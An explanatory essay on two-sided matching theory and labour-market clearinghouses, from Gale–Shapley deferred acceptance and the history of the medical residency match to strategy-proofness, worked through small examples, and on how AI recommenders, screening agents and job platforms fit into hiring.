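# AI as a labour market matchmaker and the design of fair clearinghouses

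## What is a job-market clearinghouse, and where does AI do the matching?

A job-market clearinghouse is a body that collects rankings from both sides of a labour market and assigns workers to employers by a fixed rule. The best known is the National Resident Matching Program, which places newly qualified doctors in American hospitals. Medical students rank the training programmes that interviewed them, the programmes rank the students, and an algorithm fills about forty thousand posts in a single run. Such a run, or the yearly system of runs, is called a central match.

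Most people never go through a clearinghouse. They find work by searching and applying, and AI systems now play a part at every stage. They choose which vacancies a person sees, score applications, conduct some interviews and write many cover letters. Economists who study clearinghouses have learned a lot about what goes wrong when a third party stands between workers and jobs. How much of that applies to AI depends on what the AI is doing.

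Workers care which employer they work for and employers care which workers they hire, so each side has to choose the other, and wages alone cannot arrange that. Wages do some of the sorting, but a hospital with two hundred applicants for ten posts usually picks among them rather than cutting the pay until only ten are left. Price can settle a market for wheat because buyers will accept any tonne of the right grade and farmers do not mind who gets it, so the price moves until supply and demand match.

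The theory starts with each participant's preference list, the ranking they submit of the partners they would accept. Anyone left off the list counts as unacceptable. A blocking pair is a worker and an employer who are not matched with each other but, according to their lists, would both prefer to be. Such a pair can undo the assignment by making their own arrangement. A match is stable if it has no blocking pair and gives nobody an unacceptable partner. A stable match may still be unfair and leave many participants disappointed.

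### Deferred acceptance by hand

In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable match always exists, however participants rank their options. Their proof gives an algorithm for finding one, called deferred acceptance, in which one side proposes and the other holds its best offers until the proposals stop. An example with three workers and three jobs is enough to show how it works.

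| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | depot |
| Ben | clinic | depot | library |
| Cleo | library | clinic | depot |
| Clinic | Cleo | Ben | Ana |
| Library | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
| Depot | Ana | Ben | Cleo |

With the workers proposing, it goes like this:

1. Ana and Ben both apply to the clinic, and Cleo applies to the library. The clinic ranks Ben above Ana, so it holds Ben and turns Ana away. The library holds Cleo.
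2. Ana applies to the library, her next choice. The library ranks her above Cleo, so it holds Ana and releases Cleo.
3. Cleo applies to the clinic, which ranks her above Ben. The clinic holds Cleo and releases Ben.
4. Ben applies to the depot, which has had no other applicant and holds him. Everyone now has a place, the proposals stop and the holds become final.

Ana goes to the library, Ben to the depot and Cleo to the clinic. Each worker got their second choice, so there is only one job each would have liked better. Ana and Ben would both rather be at the clinic, but the clinic ranks Cleo first, Ben second and Ana last. Cleo would rather be at the library, but the library has Ana, its favourite. The match therefore has no blocking pairs.

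The same reasoning works for any lists. The algorithm must stop because nobody applies to the same job twice. Three workers and three jobs allow at most nine applications, and this run took six. If a worker would still prefer a different job on her list at the end, she must have applied to it earlier and been rejected, either because the employer found her unacceptable or because it had someone it ranked higher. An employer that found her unacceptable has no reason to defect with her. Neither does one that had someone better, because employers only replace a held applicant with one they rank higher. Employers with several places hold that many applicants, and some people go unmatched if the numbers are uneven, but the argument still holds in both cases.

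The delay in accepting affects whether applicants can gain by lying. Suppose each employer had to accept for good in the round in which an application arrived. The clinic would take Ben, the library would take Cleo, and Ana, rejected by her true first choice, would be left with the depot. She could have done better by falsely listing the library first, because it would have taken her over Cleo. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, so immediate acceptance is not strategy-proof. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that proposes, but not for the side that receives the proposals.

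All this takes a minute on paper, but each round might take a fortnight by telephone, with interviews to hold and people who want a week to think. A market can then fail to process enough applications, interviews or offers in the time available, which is called congestion. Employers who fear being left with an empty post may respond by making offers earlier than their rivals, who then move earlier still. This drift to ever earlier dates, before good information exists, is called unravelling. In the 1940s, American hospitals were signing up medical students as much as two years before graduation, and the doctors' central match eventually remedied this.

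### Four ways to fill a job

A clearinghouse is one of several ways to match workers with jobs. The arrangements below differ mainly in who decides each match and how much information participants must give beforehand.

| Arrangement | Who settles the pairing | What people state in advance | When it is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open search | Worker and employer | Nothing | When the two sign |
| Job board with a recommender | Worker and employer, mostly from what the system shows them | A profile or a vacancy; the system guesses the rest | When the two sign |
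| Assignment by a platform | The platform | Availability and terms, sometimes skills | Usually when the worker accepts the task |
| Clearinghouse with binding results | A fixed rule applied to both sides' lists | A preference list | At once, for everybody |

Economists usually analyse open search with the search-and-matching model of Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, in which unemployment persists partly because workers and vacancies take time to find each other. The model implies that the internet should have lowered unemployment. Equitable Growth's *How job-matching technologies can build a fairer and more efficient...* (2018) relays the economist John Quiggin's complaint that it did not, though the dot-com bust and the 2007 recession could have outweighed any benefit from job boards. The same article notes that online boards made vacancies easier to find but created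 a new obstacle by raising the average number of applications per job-seeker and per opening.

A recommender decides which vacancies or candidates a user sees, and in what order. Unlike a system that assigns people outright, it leaves both sides free to choose, but it can still lead to an unstable match by hiding options. In the example with six lists, if the recommender never shows Ana the library's vacancy, she applies to the clinic, loses to Ben, and takes the depot job. Ben stays at the clinic and Cleo at the library. Ana and the library would each prefer the other to their current match, so they are a blocking pair, but neither will ever find out. Running deferred acceptance afterwards would not fix this, because the library would be missing from Ana's list. The result would be stable for the submitted lists but unstable for the preferences people would have had if they had seen every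 option.

A platform that assigns work, as a ride-hailing company does when it sends a particular driver to a particular passenger, can pursue any goal it likes. If it wants workers to get jobs as high on their lists as possible, the best it can do in the example is to send Ana to the clinic, Cleo to the library and Ben to the depot. Two workers then have their first choice and Ben is no worse off than in the stable match, so this assignment is better for the workers overall. But the clinic gets its last choice. It would rather have Ben, and Ben would rather work there. If the two can contact each other, they will drop the assignment and match with each other. If the platform controls contact, as a ride-hailing company largely does, the assignment can last. Stability matters most where people are free to leave, as they are in most employment.

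In a clearinghouse, the participants agree beforehand to accept the result. This also limits the harm from changes during the holding stage. The clinic could drop Ben for Cleo without harming him much, because he had not resigned from another job, turned down the depot or signed a lease near the clinic.

### Where the AI sits

AI now works for all three parties to a hire: the platform, the employer and the worker.

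Job platforms use AI to rank matches and sometimes to assign them. The largest job sites rely mainly on recommenders and are far larger than any central match. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Creating a LinkedIn Competitor to Help You Find a Job* reported that in September 2025 LinkedIn had more than one billion members, while Indeed had 615 million job-seekers and 27 hires a minute. If that rate holds around the clock, it comes to about 14 million hires a year, several hundred times the number of posts in the American doctors' match. Job sites have been adding language models to their older ranking software. Rumage (2025) reported in *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Jobs Platform* that Indeed's "Invite to Apply" feature, for instance, used OpenAI's models to tell users why a job suited them. Such an explanation also gives users a reason to want the jobs ranked first.

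In September 2025 OpenAI's CEO of applications, Fidji Simo, announced a marketplace of the company's own, the OpenAI Jobs Platform, which would use AI to "find the perfect matches between what companies need and what workers can offer" (Simo, 2025, *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*). OpenAI also announced certificates of skill in using AI, which it aimed to award to 10 million Americans by 2030. A spokesperson said the platform could launch in mid-2026 (Fortune, 2025). In December OpenAI still called it "upcoming" and had added the freelance marketplace Upwork to its partners, which already included Indeed, an obvious competitor (OpenAI, 2025). In January 2026 the head of the project, Chaya Nayak, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company planned to launch the platform "soon", and described a "feedback loop" in which hiring outcomes would shape later training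 (Nayak, 2026, *Testimony of Chaya Nayak*).

By March 2026, however, Simo was telling staff to pause all "side quests", as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) recounts, and the company shut its video app, Sora. The jobs platform was not among the projects reported cut, and *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) still listed it as active in mid-April, with the same mid-2026 launch date. That date has passed, and there seems to be no public record of a launch. Simo and Nayak described a recommender combined with certificates, and neither mentioned collecting rankings from workers and employers or binding anyone to the result.

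On the employer's side, AI mostly does screening and interviewing. A screening model scores or filters applicants, and newer products build the model into an agent that also looks for candidates and questions them. LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2 on October 1, 2026, with the upgrade reaching existing English-language customers from November. The company says over 20,000 firms use its hiring agents after a year of general availability. Recruiters using the assistant review 83% fewer profiles to find qualified candidates, and its automated prescreening takes a median of six minutes.

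LinkedIn also reports that applicants whom the assistant rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower. This may not mean the ratings are accurate, because recruiters use them to decide whom to interview, so a high rating could raise a person's chances even if it measured nothing. The 83% drop in profiles opened is more revealing. A recruiter who opens a sixth as many profiles saves a great deal of time, but also leaves the software to make most of the decision about who might be hired. Ana's trouble with the library could just as easily start with the library's recruiting software.

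Hiring Assistant can be called a platform agent, an AI assistant that a matching platform supplies to its users. Employers can also buy AI hiring tools from independent vendors, some of which are expanding to cover the whole hiring process. Humanly, for example, bought the recruitment-marketing firm CareerArc in October 2026. The EU's AI Act will class such products as high-risk from December 2027 (Stan 2026, *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools*). *The Coasean Singularity*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of what AI agents may do to markets, cites a 2025 study by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which job-seekers interviewed by an AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by people.

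Workers use AI to write, search and apply, often through general chatbots. Shahidi and colleagues also cite work by Emma Wiles and others in which algorithmic help with application essays raised hiring rates significantly. Among specialised tools, OpenJobs' *Find your next technical role* advertises a small service for technical jobs that stores a person's career history, drafts a tailored résumé and answers for each vacancy, and leaves them for the user to approve and submit on the employer's own site. A tool that also chose the vacancies would be a full personal agent, an AI system that acts for one worker or employer and is not run by the platform. AI drafting already affects employers, and *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a 'vicious cycle'* (Fore, 2026) describes hiring managers sifting through AI-generated and fake applications.

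None of these products is a clearinghouse. Most AI matching today is recommendation and screening, and Gale and Shapley's theorem covers neither. The theorem assumes that participants have ranked every partner they would accept, that the rule works on all the lists together, and that nobody's ranking depends on who else gets hired where. Ordinary hiring routinely breaks the second condition. A worker whose offer lapses on Friday must answer before she hears from the employer she prefers, and no algorithm holds the first offer open while she waits. So no theorem guarantees that a job board's matches are stable, or that a worker can safely tell its AI assistant the truth about which jobs she would settle for. Either might be true of a particular site, but someone would have to show it for that site.

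Ranked lists are also hard to produce in a large market. A medical student ranks perhaps a dozen programmes after visiting or at least talking to each, but someone looking for office work in a large city faces thousands of vacancies and could not rank them all. An AI agent could help, but Shahidi and colleagues identify two ways it can fail to learn what its user wants. Either the user cannot state it fully or consistently, or the agent misreads what the user did state. Both problems get worse as the user cares about more things. In their example of housing, a seller cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about commute, schools, neighbours, layout and much else. A job seeker is more like the buyer, with many things to weigh.

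Yet the same authors think that AI may eventually make clearinghouse-like designs practical in places where they never were. If an agent could learn a person's preferences with little effort, verify identities and enforce commitments, then mechanisms that had been attractive only in theory could run at scale. An agent might, for instance, rank two thousand vacancies, which no person would do by hand. But they also think that workers and employers may each have good reason to adopt agents and collectively end up with a worse market than before, and they regard the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

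## Why do job markets adopt a central match, and why do some matches collapse?

American hospitals began offering internships around 1900, and for decades they offered more of them than there were medical graduates to take them. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) traces how competition for good interns led to unravelling, in which hospitals made appointments earlier and earlier. In the mid-1920s the Presbyterian Hospital in New York announced that it would wait until April of the students' final year and hoped others would do the same, but it soon gave up. By 1939 hospitals were making most appointments around Christmas of the final year, and by 1944 at the start of the third year, two years before the job began.

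Almost everyone disliked early hiring. Hospitals were choosing people whose final grades they had not seen, and students lost much of their last year to job-hunting. But a hospital that stopped hiring early on its own would lose its candidates. Roth describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does best by moving early, though all would be better off if nobody did.

The medical schools ended the deadlock, since early hiring disrupted them and brought them no benefit. In 1945 they agreed to release no transcripts or letters of reference until the end of the third year. Hospitals waited for these documents, and when the schools moved the release date later in the following years, hiring moved with it. The schools had to act together. Those in New York City had tried a similar rule alone a year earlier, but quickly dropped it after finding that hospitals in two neighbouring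 cities were filling all their posts before the third year ended.

Once the dates were under control, the market became congested. A student who had an offer from her third-choice hospital and was on the waiting list at her second wanted to delay her answer as long as possible, while the hospital that had made the offer wanted an answer before its other candidates went elsewhere. In 1945 the medical associations gave students ten days to decide. By 1949 the American Hospital Association was rejecting twelve hours as too long, and hospitals could submit telegrams in advance for delivery at 12:01 a.m. The 1950 rules restored the twelve-hour period but banned telephone calls until it ended.

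The associations then tried a central match, at first as a rehearsal with no jobs at stake. The trial rule first paired students and hospitals that had given each other the top rating, then moved on to pairs with one top rating and one second rating, and so on. Students noticed that anyone who put an ambitious choice first and missed it could find their second choice already full, even if that hospital had given them its top rating. The organisers replaced the rule before the first real run, for the 1951–52 market, and thought the change so minor that they barely publicised it.

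Roth proved that the replacement always produces a stable match for the submitted lists. It gives the same result as deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing, which later led to a dispute over whom it favoured. The doctors had therefore been using an equivalent of Gale and Shapley's algorithm for ten years before Gale and Shapley published theirs. In its first year the match placed 98% of the 5,681 students who took part, 84% of them at the hospital they had ranked first. But hospitals had offered 10,414 posts, so most rules would have pleased students that year. The participation rate is better evidence that the algorithm worked, because joining was voluntary and over 95% of eligible students and hospitals did so. The rate stayed high until the early 1970s.

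### The British regional matches

The American record doesn't show whether the doctors needed a stable match or whether any central match would have worked. Britain's regional matches provided an unplanned test. New doctors there needed two six-month posts, one in medicine and one in surgery, and by the late 1960s consultants (senior hospital doctors) were promising posts up to eighteen months before graduation. After a Royal Commission reported on the problem, more than a dozen regional matches started up. Nobody yet knew that the choice of algorithm mattered, so different regions wrote different ones. Roth (1991) obtained precise descriptions of seven of them for *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*.

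| Scheme and starting date | Rule | Stable? | Fate by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Lowest product of the two ranks first; ties favour consultants | Often not | Collapsed three times, finally about 1981 |
| Newcastle, 1967 | The same, but ties favour students | Often not | Ended in 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Consultants' first choices, then their second choices, and so on | Often not | Gave way to the 1969 scheme |
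| Edinburgh, 1969 | Adapted deferred acceptance | Yes, apart from rare timetable clashes | Still running |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Adapted deferred acceptance | Nearly always | Still running |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Highest total of points for ranks | Often not | Still running |
| Cambridge, 1978 | Highest total of points, with consultants' choices counting most | Often not | Still running |

The rule in Birmingham and Newcastle multiplies the rank the student gives the consultant by the rank the consultant gives the student, then fills posts in order from the lowest product up. The earlier example with Ana, Ben and Cleo shows the problem with this rule. Each cell below shows the rank the worker gives the job times the rank the employer gives the worker.

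| | Clinic | Library | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Ben | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Cleo | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Four pairs tie on 2. Newcastle broke ties in favour of the student's own first choice, so Ben gets the clinic, Cleo gets the library and Ana is left with the depot. But Ana prefers the library to the depot and the library prefers Ana to Cleo, so Ana and the library are a blocking pair.

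Ana and the library can fix this with one conversation before the match. If Ana agrees to list the library first, their product falls to 1, and no list that anyone else submits can separate them. Cleo then loses the first choice she would otherwise have had. The clinic prefers her to Ben, but her product with the clinic is the same as his, the tie goes to Ben, and she drops to the depot. If she makes her own deal with the clinic, Ben goes to the depot instead, and private bargaining has produced the same match as deferred acceptance would have. Birmingham's tie-break would have produced that match directly in this small example, but Roth gives a larger one in which both versions fail, and he proved that no rule of this priority type can guarantee stability.

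Honest participants lose more in a larger market. Suppose a consultant's three favourite students have all made deals elsewhere, and his fourth choice, who is still free, also ranks him fourth. The product of their rankings is 16. Roth points out that the consultant could end up with his fifteenth choice, since a student he ranks fifteenth who ranks him first has a product of 15, which takes priority over 16. Each deal therefore gives the people left out a stronger reason to make their own.

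Newcastle's scheme ended because students and consultants were agreeing on posts before the match. The region had 202 posts and at most 130 graduates of its own each year, so consultants in outlying hospitals began filling posts privately, and the practice spread to the teaching hospitals. Shortly before the scheme ended, students and consultants submitted only a first preference in up to 80% of cases. The health service controlled the posts and could make the results binding, but it could not stop people from agreeing beforehand what to write on their forms.

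A shortage of graduates was not enough on its own to make a match collapse. The postgraduate dean at Newcastle blamed the shortage for the collapse there, but Cardiff also regularly had more posts than graduates, and its match survived.

London Hospital and Cambridge are harder to explain. The London scheme gave 20 points for a first choice, 14 for a second, 9 for a third and 5 for a fourth, and chose the assignment with the highest total. It could split up two people who had ranked each other first if that raised the overall total, so a private deal was less certain to work than in Newcastle. Each scheme also served a single small medical school where people knew each other. An organiser told Roth that turning down an allocated post would be "considered pretty bad form". Participants may also have learned to coordinate their lists, in which case the results could have been stable in practice.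 Roth could not tell which explanation was right without seeing the lists.

There are only seven cases, and the regions differed in more than their algorithms. Still, the failure of the three priority schemes shows that a match can collapse even when it is centralized. The survival of the two points schemes suggests that an unstable rule can last if people have trouble finding or using the opportunities it leaves for better matches.

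### The same rules in a laboratory

*The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (Kagel and Roth, 2000) compared the Newcastle rule with deferred acceptance in identical artificial markets, to remove the differences between regions. Each session had six "firms" and six "workers", half of each labelled high productivity. A high-productivity partner was worth about $15 and a low-productivity one about $5, varying by up to a dollar either way with individual taste. Participants who stayed unmatched earned nothing. Each market had three hiring periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the last, but a firm could make only one offer per period, so anyone who waited risked running out of time to match.

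Each session began with ten markets without a central match. Early hiring cost participants an average of $5.46 per market in the first five and $7.74 in the next five, so the experimenters had reproduced unravelling. They then ran fifteen more markets with a central match in the last period. Three sessions used the Newcastle rule and three used deferred acceptance, with the same instructions. Early hiring fell at first under both rules. By the last five markets, however, it cost $6.14 per market under the Newcastle rule, with an average of three blocking pairs in the final assignments, and $1.74 under deferred acceptance, with an average of one.

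Most firms kept making early offers, which surprised the experimenters, who had expected people to try the new system. Some of these firms failed to hire anyone early, ended up in the central match by accident and learned from the results. Under the Newcastle rule, the match sometimes gave high-productivity participants a low-productivity partner, so they went back to hiring early. Under deferred acceptance such mismatches were rare, and workers were the first to adjust. From the twentieth market on, high-productivity workers refused every offer made in the earliest period, although firms kept making them. Organisers of central matches usually focus on persuading employers, but Kagel and Roth suggest paying more attention to workers.

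The difference also depended on the stakes. In other sessions, the experimenters cut the value of a match between two high-productivity participants by $5, so ending up with a poor partner meant a smaller loss. Early hiring by these participants then fell sharply under both rules and changed little afterwards. With only three main sessions per rule, the dollar figures are rough, but the gap between the rules is in the same direction as in the British record, and regional differences can't explain it.

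### Gastroenterologists and judges' clerks

Even a stable match can fail. American gastroenterologists had one for fellowships, the specialist training posts that follow a hospital residency, from 1986 until it collapsed in the late 1990s. *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market* (Niederle and Roth, 2003) reports that only three of about a hundred markets organised around stable clearinghouses had failed in this way. Kagel and Roth mention two other withdrawals from stable matches, by Vancouver law firms in 1995 and by the dental specialty of periodontics in 1997.

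The trouble began when a staffing review in 1993–94 concluded that the country needed fewer gastroenterologists. The specialty's leaders endorsed cutting the number of fellows by 25–50% over five years and required a third year of training from the summer of 1996. Young doctors turned away from the specialty faster than hospitals cut posts. The number of applicants fell from 658 in 1992 to 277 in 1996, when there were fewer applicants than posts for the first time.

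| Year | Posts in the match | Applicants | Advertised posts withdrawn before the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 337 | 433 | 4% |
| 1996 | 298 | 277 | 5% |
| 1997 | 213 | 240 | 16% |
| 1998 | 99 | 148 | 44% |
| 1999 | 14 | not reported | 60% |

A quarter of the posts in the 1996 match went unfilled. The next year, programmes began hiring before the match to avoid being left with empty posts again. By 1998 the match had three applicants for every two remaining posts, so applicants also had reason to accept early offers. Nobody tried to hold a match in 2000.

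A shortage of applicants was probably not enough to cause the collapse. McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2005), in *The collapse of a medical clearinghouse (and why such failures are rare)*, found that a fall in the number of applicants caused a match to collapse only when employers could detect it before the applicants did. The match survived when both sides could see an imbalance. In 1996, hospitals saw that they were receiving fewer applications. Applicants could not see this, so they did not know how much their position had strengthened and would accept early offers that they might otherwise have refused.

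The collapse made it possible to compare the market with and without a match. Niederle and Roth used data on 9,180 gastroenterologists to measure the share who had left the hospital where they did their residency. That share was 7.9 percentage points higher in the match years than before them, and fell by 9.6 points between the later match years and the period after the collapse. The same doctors' earlier moves, from medical school to residency, showed no such drop, so the specialty had not just begun to attract people who disliked moving. In this specialty, the figures count against some theorists' argument that early hiring works as a kind of insurance and leaves the market as wide as before, although only three years of fellows had finished after the collapse. The gastroenterologists later set out to revive their match. *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement* (Niederle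 and Roth, 2007) reports that the specialty first had to adopt policies that made it safe for employers to wait, since the algorithm was not the problem.

Federal judges have relied on agreed dates for hiring law clerks, the recent graduates who assist them for a year or two, but these agreements keep breaking down. In 1998 the judiciary's governing body scrapped its own timetable, which allowed applications from February 1 and interviews from March 1, because so many judges were ignoring it. A few years later, judges were making offers almost two years ahead. A later hiring plan also broke down, and Above the Law, a legal news site, called it "pretty much dead". OSCAR, the courts' online application system, at first held back applications from second-year students, much as medical schools had once held back transcripts. This had little effect because students emailed the judges or sent paper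 copies, whereas hospitals could not easily get the information that medical schools withheld.

The judges tried again with students who entered law school in 2017. OSCAR's *Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan, 3rd and 4th Pilot Years* (2020) barred applications before noon on June 14, 2021, and any contact, interview or offer before noon the next day. Tipping the Scales' *Law Clerk Hiring Plan Gets Extension* reported that Merrick Garland, then an appeals judge, said the plan let judges see more applicants and assess them better. The plan was still in force in 2026, but it was voluntary. Lat, who writes the legal newsletter *Original Jurisdiction*, describes the judges who follow it as mostly liberals or Democratic appointees. Critics complained of a mad scramble in the single day between applications and interviews, and the organisers adjusted the timetable for that summer. American hospitals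 had the same problem in the late 1940s. A common starting date squeezes all the offers into a few hours and still requires someone to decide first.

### Do better matches make better careers?

A match can keep hiring on schedule without putting people in jobs that suit them better. The US Army ran a rare direct test in its internal job market, which moves over 14,000 officers a year to new posts. Davis, Greenberg and Jones (2023), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, divided it into 115 separate markets by rank and occupation and randomly assigned some to deferred acceptance, with the officers proposing and the Army's career managers reviewing the results. In the rest, career managers matched officers by hand, using the same kind of preference lists.

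Officers in the deferred acceptance markets were less likely to leave the Army in the first year. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, or 16.7% of the rate in the other markets, which implies rates of about 5.5% and 6.6%. After two years, when 15.1% of the comparison group had left, the difference had shrunk to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In the 2023 version of their paper, Davis and colleagues ruled out a two-year reduction of more than 1.5 points. They also warned that the first-year result depended on the adjustment for testing many outcomes at once. On average, the algorithm made no detectable difference to performance evaluations or promotions, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out large gains.

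One reason may be that the two methods often produced the same pairings. In both groups, about 45% of matches paired an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first, far more than chance would produce among near-identical posts in the same unit. Davis and colleagues conclude that many of these pairs had agreed on their rankings beforehand. A career manager can spot mutual first choices without a computer, and any stable match must include them. So the officers were making deals like those in Newcastle, even though people without a deal fare much better under deferred acceptance.

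The algorithm did help where the managers were new to the job. In those markets, first-year retention rose by 1.9 points and promotion by 2.9 points, and managers finished their matches six and a half days sooner. The Army now uses deferred acceptance throughout this market. Reducing the managers' work may be enough to justify this change, even if the average officer's career changes little.

An employer and its staff may also want different matches. Cowgill, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Matching on the Job?*, studied a large organisation that used deferred acceptance to assign workers to managers and also had its own algorithm for scoring the value of each pairing. The assignment that would have suited the firm best scored 33% above random assignment within job categories, while the match based on people's preferences scored only 5% above. But workers and managers ranked their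 partners about 38 percentiles higher in the preference-based match, and liked the firm's ideal assignment no better than a random one.

The disagreement came partly from different goals. Strong workers and strong managers wanted to work with each other, while executives preferred to spread the talent out, since a strong worker adds little to a project that would succeed anyway. Workers also wanted jobs that would teach them new skills, while executives wanted to fill those jobs with people who already had the skills.

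The 33% is a difference in the firm's score, not a measurement of extra output. The researchers chose the firm's ideal assignment to maximise that score, so no other assignment could have scored higher. The calculation also ignores workers who would quit on learning their assignment, and the researchers say that better retention could still justify the preference-based match. The result is still a warning for AI matching, because a platform that promises "better matches" has to use some score, and if that score comes from employers, workers may see no improvement.

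### Would AI prediction restart the race?

AI could bring hiring forward by making it easier to judge people early. A model might estimate a second-year student's eventual grades, or how well she would do in a job, long before a transcript could show it. Direct evidence would be a market in which hiring dates moved earlier after employers adopted such models. The nearest historical parallel, the medical schools' 1945 embargo on transcripts and references, suggests that the worry is reasonable. Hiring followed the release of those documents, and a good enough prediction from other data would work like an early release.

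In the laboratory, the experimenters set the cost of early hiring at one or two dollars. In real markets, much of the drawback of hiring early is not knowing how a candidate will turn out. If prediction reduces that uncertainty, more employers will find it worthwhile to hire early, although each early hire should also do less harm. Another danger is that recruiting software that tracks the supply of candidates could give employers the same head start they had in the gastroenterologists' market, where they could see the shortage before applicants could. This could happen in any market where applicants have no comparable tool.

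Better forecasts might also save time without doing harm. *Strategic Decentralized Matching* (Ferdowsian, Niederle and Yariv, 2025) analyses markets in which firms make offers without a clearinghouse. In one example, two firms prefer the same worker, and both workers prefer the same firm. The less popular firm can see that it will lose its favourite, so it immediately makes an offer to the other worker, who accepts. This produces the stable match sooner. In the model, trouble can arise when delay hurts participants and they are unsure of one another's preferences, because firms then use the timing of offers to influence what workers believe about their chances. Accurate forecasts shared by everyone would reduce the problem. Private or inaccurate forecasts could lead a firm to commit to its second choice while its first was still available.

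Most ordinary vacancies open when somebody leaves, so there is no common date that employers could try to hire ahead of. Hiring is more likely to move earlier for internships, graduate schemes and clerkships, because a whole class becomes available at once and employers know this years ahead. Universities could try withholding transcripts again, but a student who wants an early offer can give her marks and coursework directly to an employer's software, much as the would-be clerks emailed their applications to the judges.

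## Is it safe to rank jobs honestly?

In the Newcastle match, a student who ranked jobs honestly could lose out to someone who had made a private deal. Under deferred acceptance, honest ranking is safe, at least for the side that proposes. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that when workers propose, no false list can get a worker a better job than her true list would, whatever lists everyone else submits. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved the same result independently. A worker therefore does not need to guess how popular a job is or what the other applicants will do.

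To see why, we can hold everybody else's lists fixed and ask which jobs Ana, from the opening example, could get by submitting different lists. These jobs are her menu. We can find it by leaving Ana out and letting the employers propose to the other two workers. Ben ends up at the clinic, Cleo at the library, and the depot has nobody. The library prefers Ana to Cleo, and the depot prefers her to an empty post, but the clinic prefers Ben. So her menu is the library and the depot, whatever list she submits. Her list only determines which of the two she gets, and deferred acceptance always gives her the one she ranked higher. Putting the clinic first doesn't hurt her, because when the clinic rejects her, the algorithm moves on to the library.

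To prove that the algorithm always picks the best item on the menu, Roth first shows that if any lie gets a worker a certain job, she could also get it by putting that job first. He then shows that if such a lie leaves her no worse off, it leaves no other worker worse off either. The last application in the honest run must go to an employer with no other applicant, or the rejected worker would have to apply again. Since the lie makes no worker worse off, nobody new applies to that employer, and the worker who sent that application gets the same job as before. Roth repeats the argument backwards, round by round, until he reaches the worker who lied and finds that she gets the same job too.

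The theorem applies to workers acting alone, but a group can sometimes do better by ranking jobs dishonestly. In the opening example, Ben ends up at the depot. If he had listed the depot first, he would still have got it, and Ana and Cleo would have got their first choices, the clinic and the library. Roth gives a similar example. Few people would change their lists as a favour to strangers, but an AI agent acting for all three workers might change Ben's to help the other two.

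### No stable rule protects both sides

Roth's second theorem is that no stable rule makes honesty safe for everyone. His proof uses three people on each side, but Manea (2016) proves it with two workers and two employers in *Matching Theory*, a set of MIT lectures.

| | First choice | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | bakery | museum |
| Eva | museum | bakery |
| Bakery | Eva | Dev |
| Museum | Dev | Eva |

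There are two stable matches here. In one, Dev goes to the bakery and Eva to the museum, so both workers get their first choice and both employers their second. In the other, Dev goes to the museum and Eva to the bakery, so both employers get their first choice. A stable rule has to produce one of these.

Whichever match the rule picks, somebody can gain by lying. If it picks the workers' favourite, the bakery can submit a list with only Eva on it. Dev can then no longer go to the bakery, and if he were left without a job, he and the museum would be a blocking pair. The only stable match for the new lists therefore sends Dev to the museum and Eva to the bakery. The rule must choose that match, so the bakery gains by lying. If the rule picks the employers' favourite instead, Dev can leave the museum off his list, and by the same reasoning the only stable match left gives him the bakery.

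The difficulty comes from requiring stability. If workers take turns choosing jobs, nobody has a reason to lie, since each worker gets the best job left and the employers' lists have no effect. But employers may then get people they would never have accepted. Manea also covers a later result by José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà, who showed that no rule makes honesty safe for everyone, even with two weaker requirements in place of stability. The rule must not give anyone an unacceptable partner, and its outcome must leave no change that would help somebody and hurt nobody.

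A designer who wants stability therefore has to choose which side to protect. Roth preferred to protect individuals and leave institutions with the temptation to lie. He thought colleges would find it harder to lie undetected, because they rank applicants partly on grades and test scores and courts already examine their choices for discrimination.

### How an employer gains by shortening its list

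When the workers propose, the bakery's trick works through a chain of rejections. If everyone is honest, Dev applies to the bakery, Eva applies to the museum, and the match ends after one round. If the bakery strikes Dev off its list, it rejects him and he applies to the museum. The museum prefers him to Eva, so it rejects her, and she applies to the bakery, which prefers her to Dev.

An employer's lie can easily backfire. In the opening example, the depot gets Ben, its second choice after Ana. If it strikes him off its list, he applies to the library, which already has Ana and turns him away, leaving Ben out of work and the depot's post empty. An employer with one post can gain by lying only if another stable match would give it a different worker, and that example has only one stable match. Roth also proved that when workers propose, an employer never needs to lie about its first choice,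 so any useful lie is about workers it ranks lower.

Employers with several posts have more ways to cheat. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, give an example with two colleges, A and B, where A has three places. If A is honest, it gets its second, third and fourth choices. If A strikes out its third choice, that student goes to B and displaces A's favourite, who then applies to A, so A gets its first, second and fourth choices. A could also claim to have only one place, but then it would get only its favourite. Kojima and Pathak proved that an employer can do at least as well by striking names off its list as by any other lie about its ranking or its number of places.

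Letting employers propose doesn't guarantee that those with several jobs to fill can safely rank workers honestly. In *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, Roth (1985) showed that no stable procedure makes honesty the best policy for colleges with several places, though several economists had assumed otherwise.

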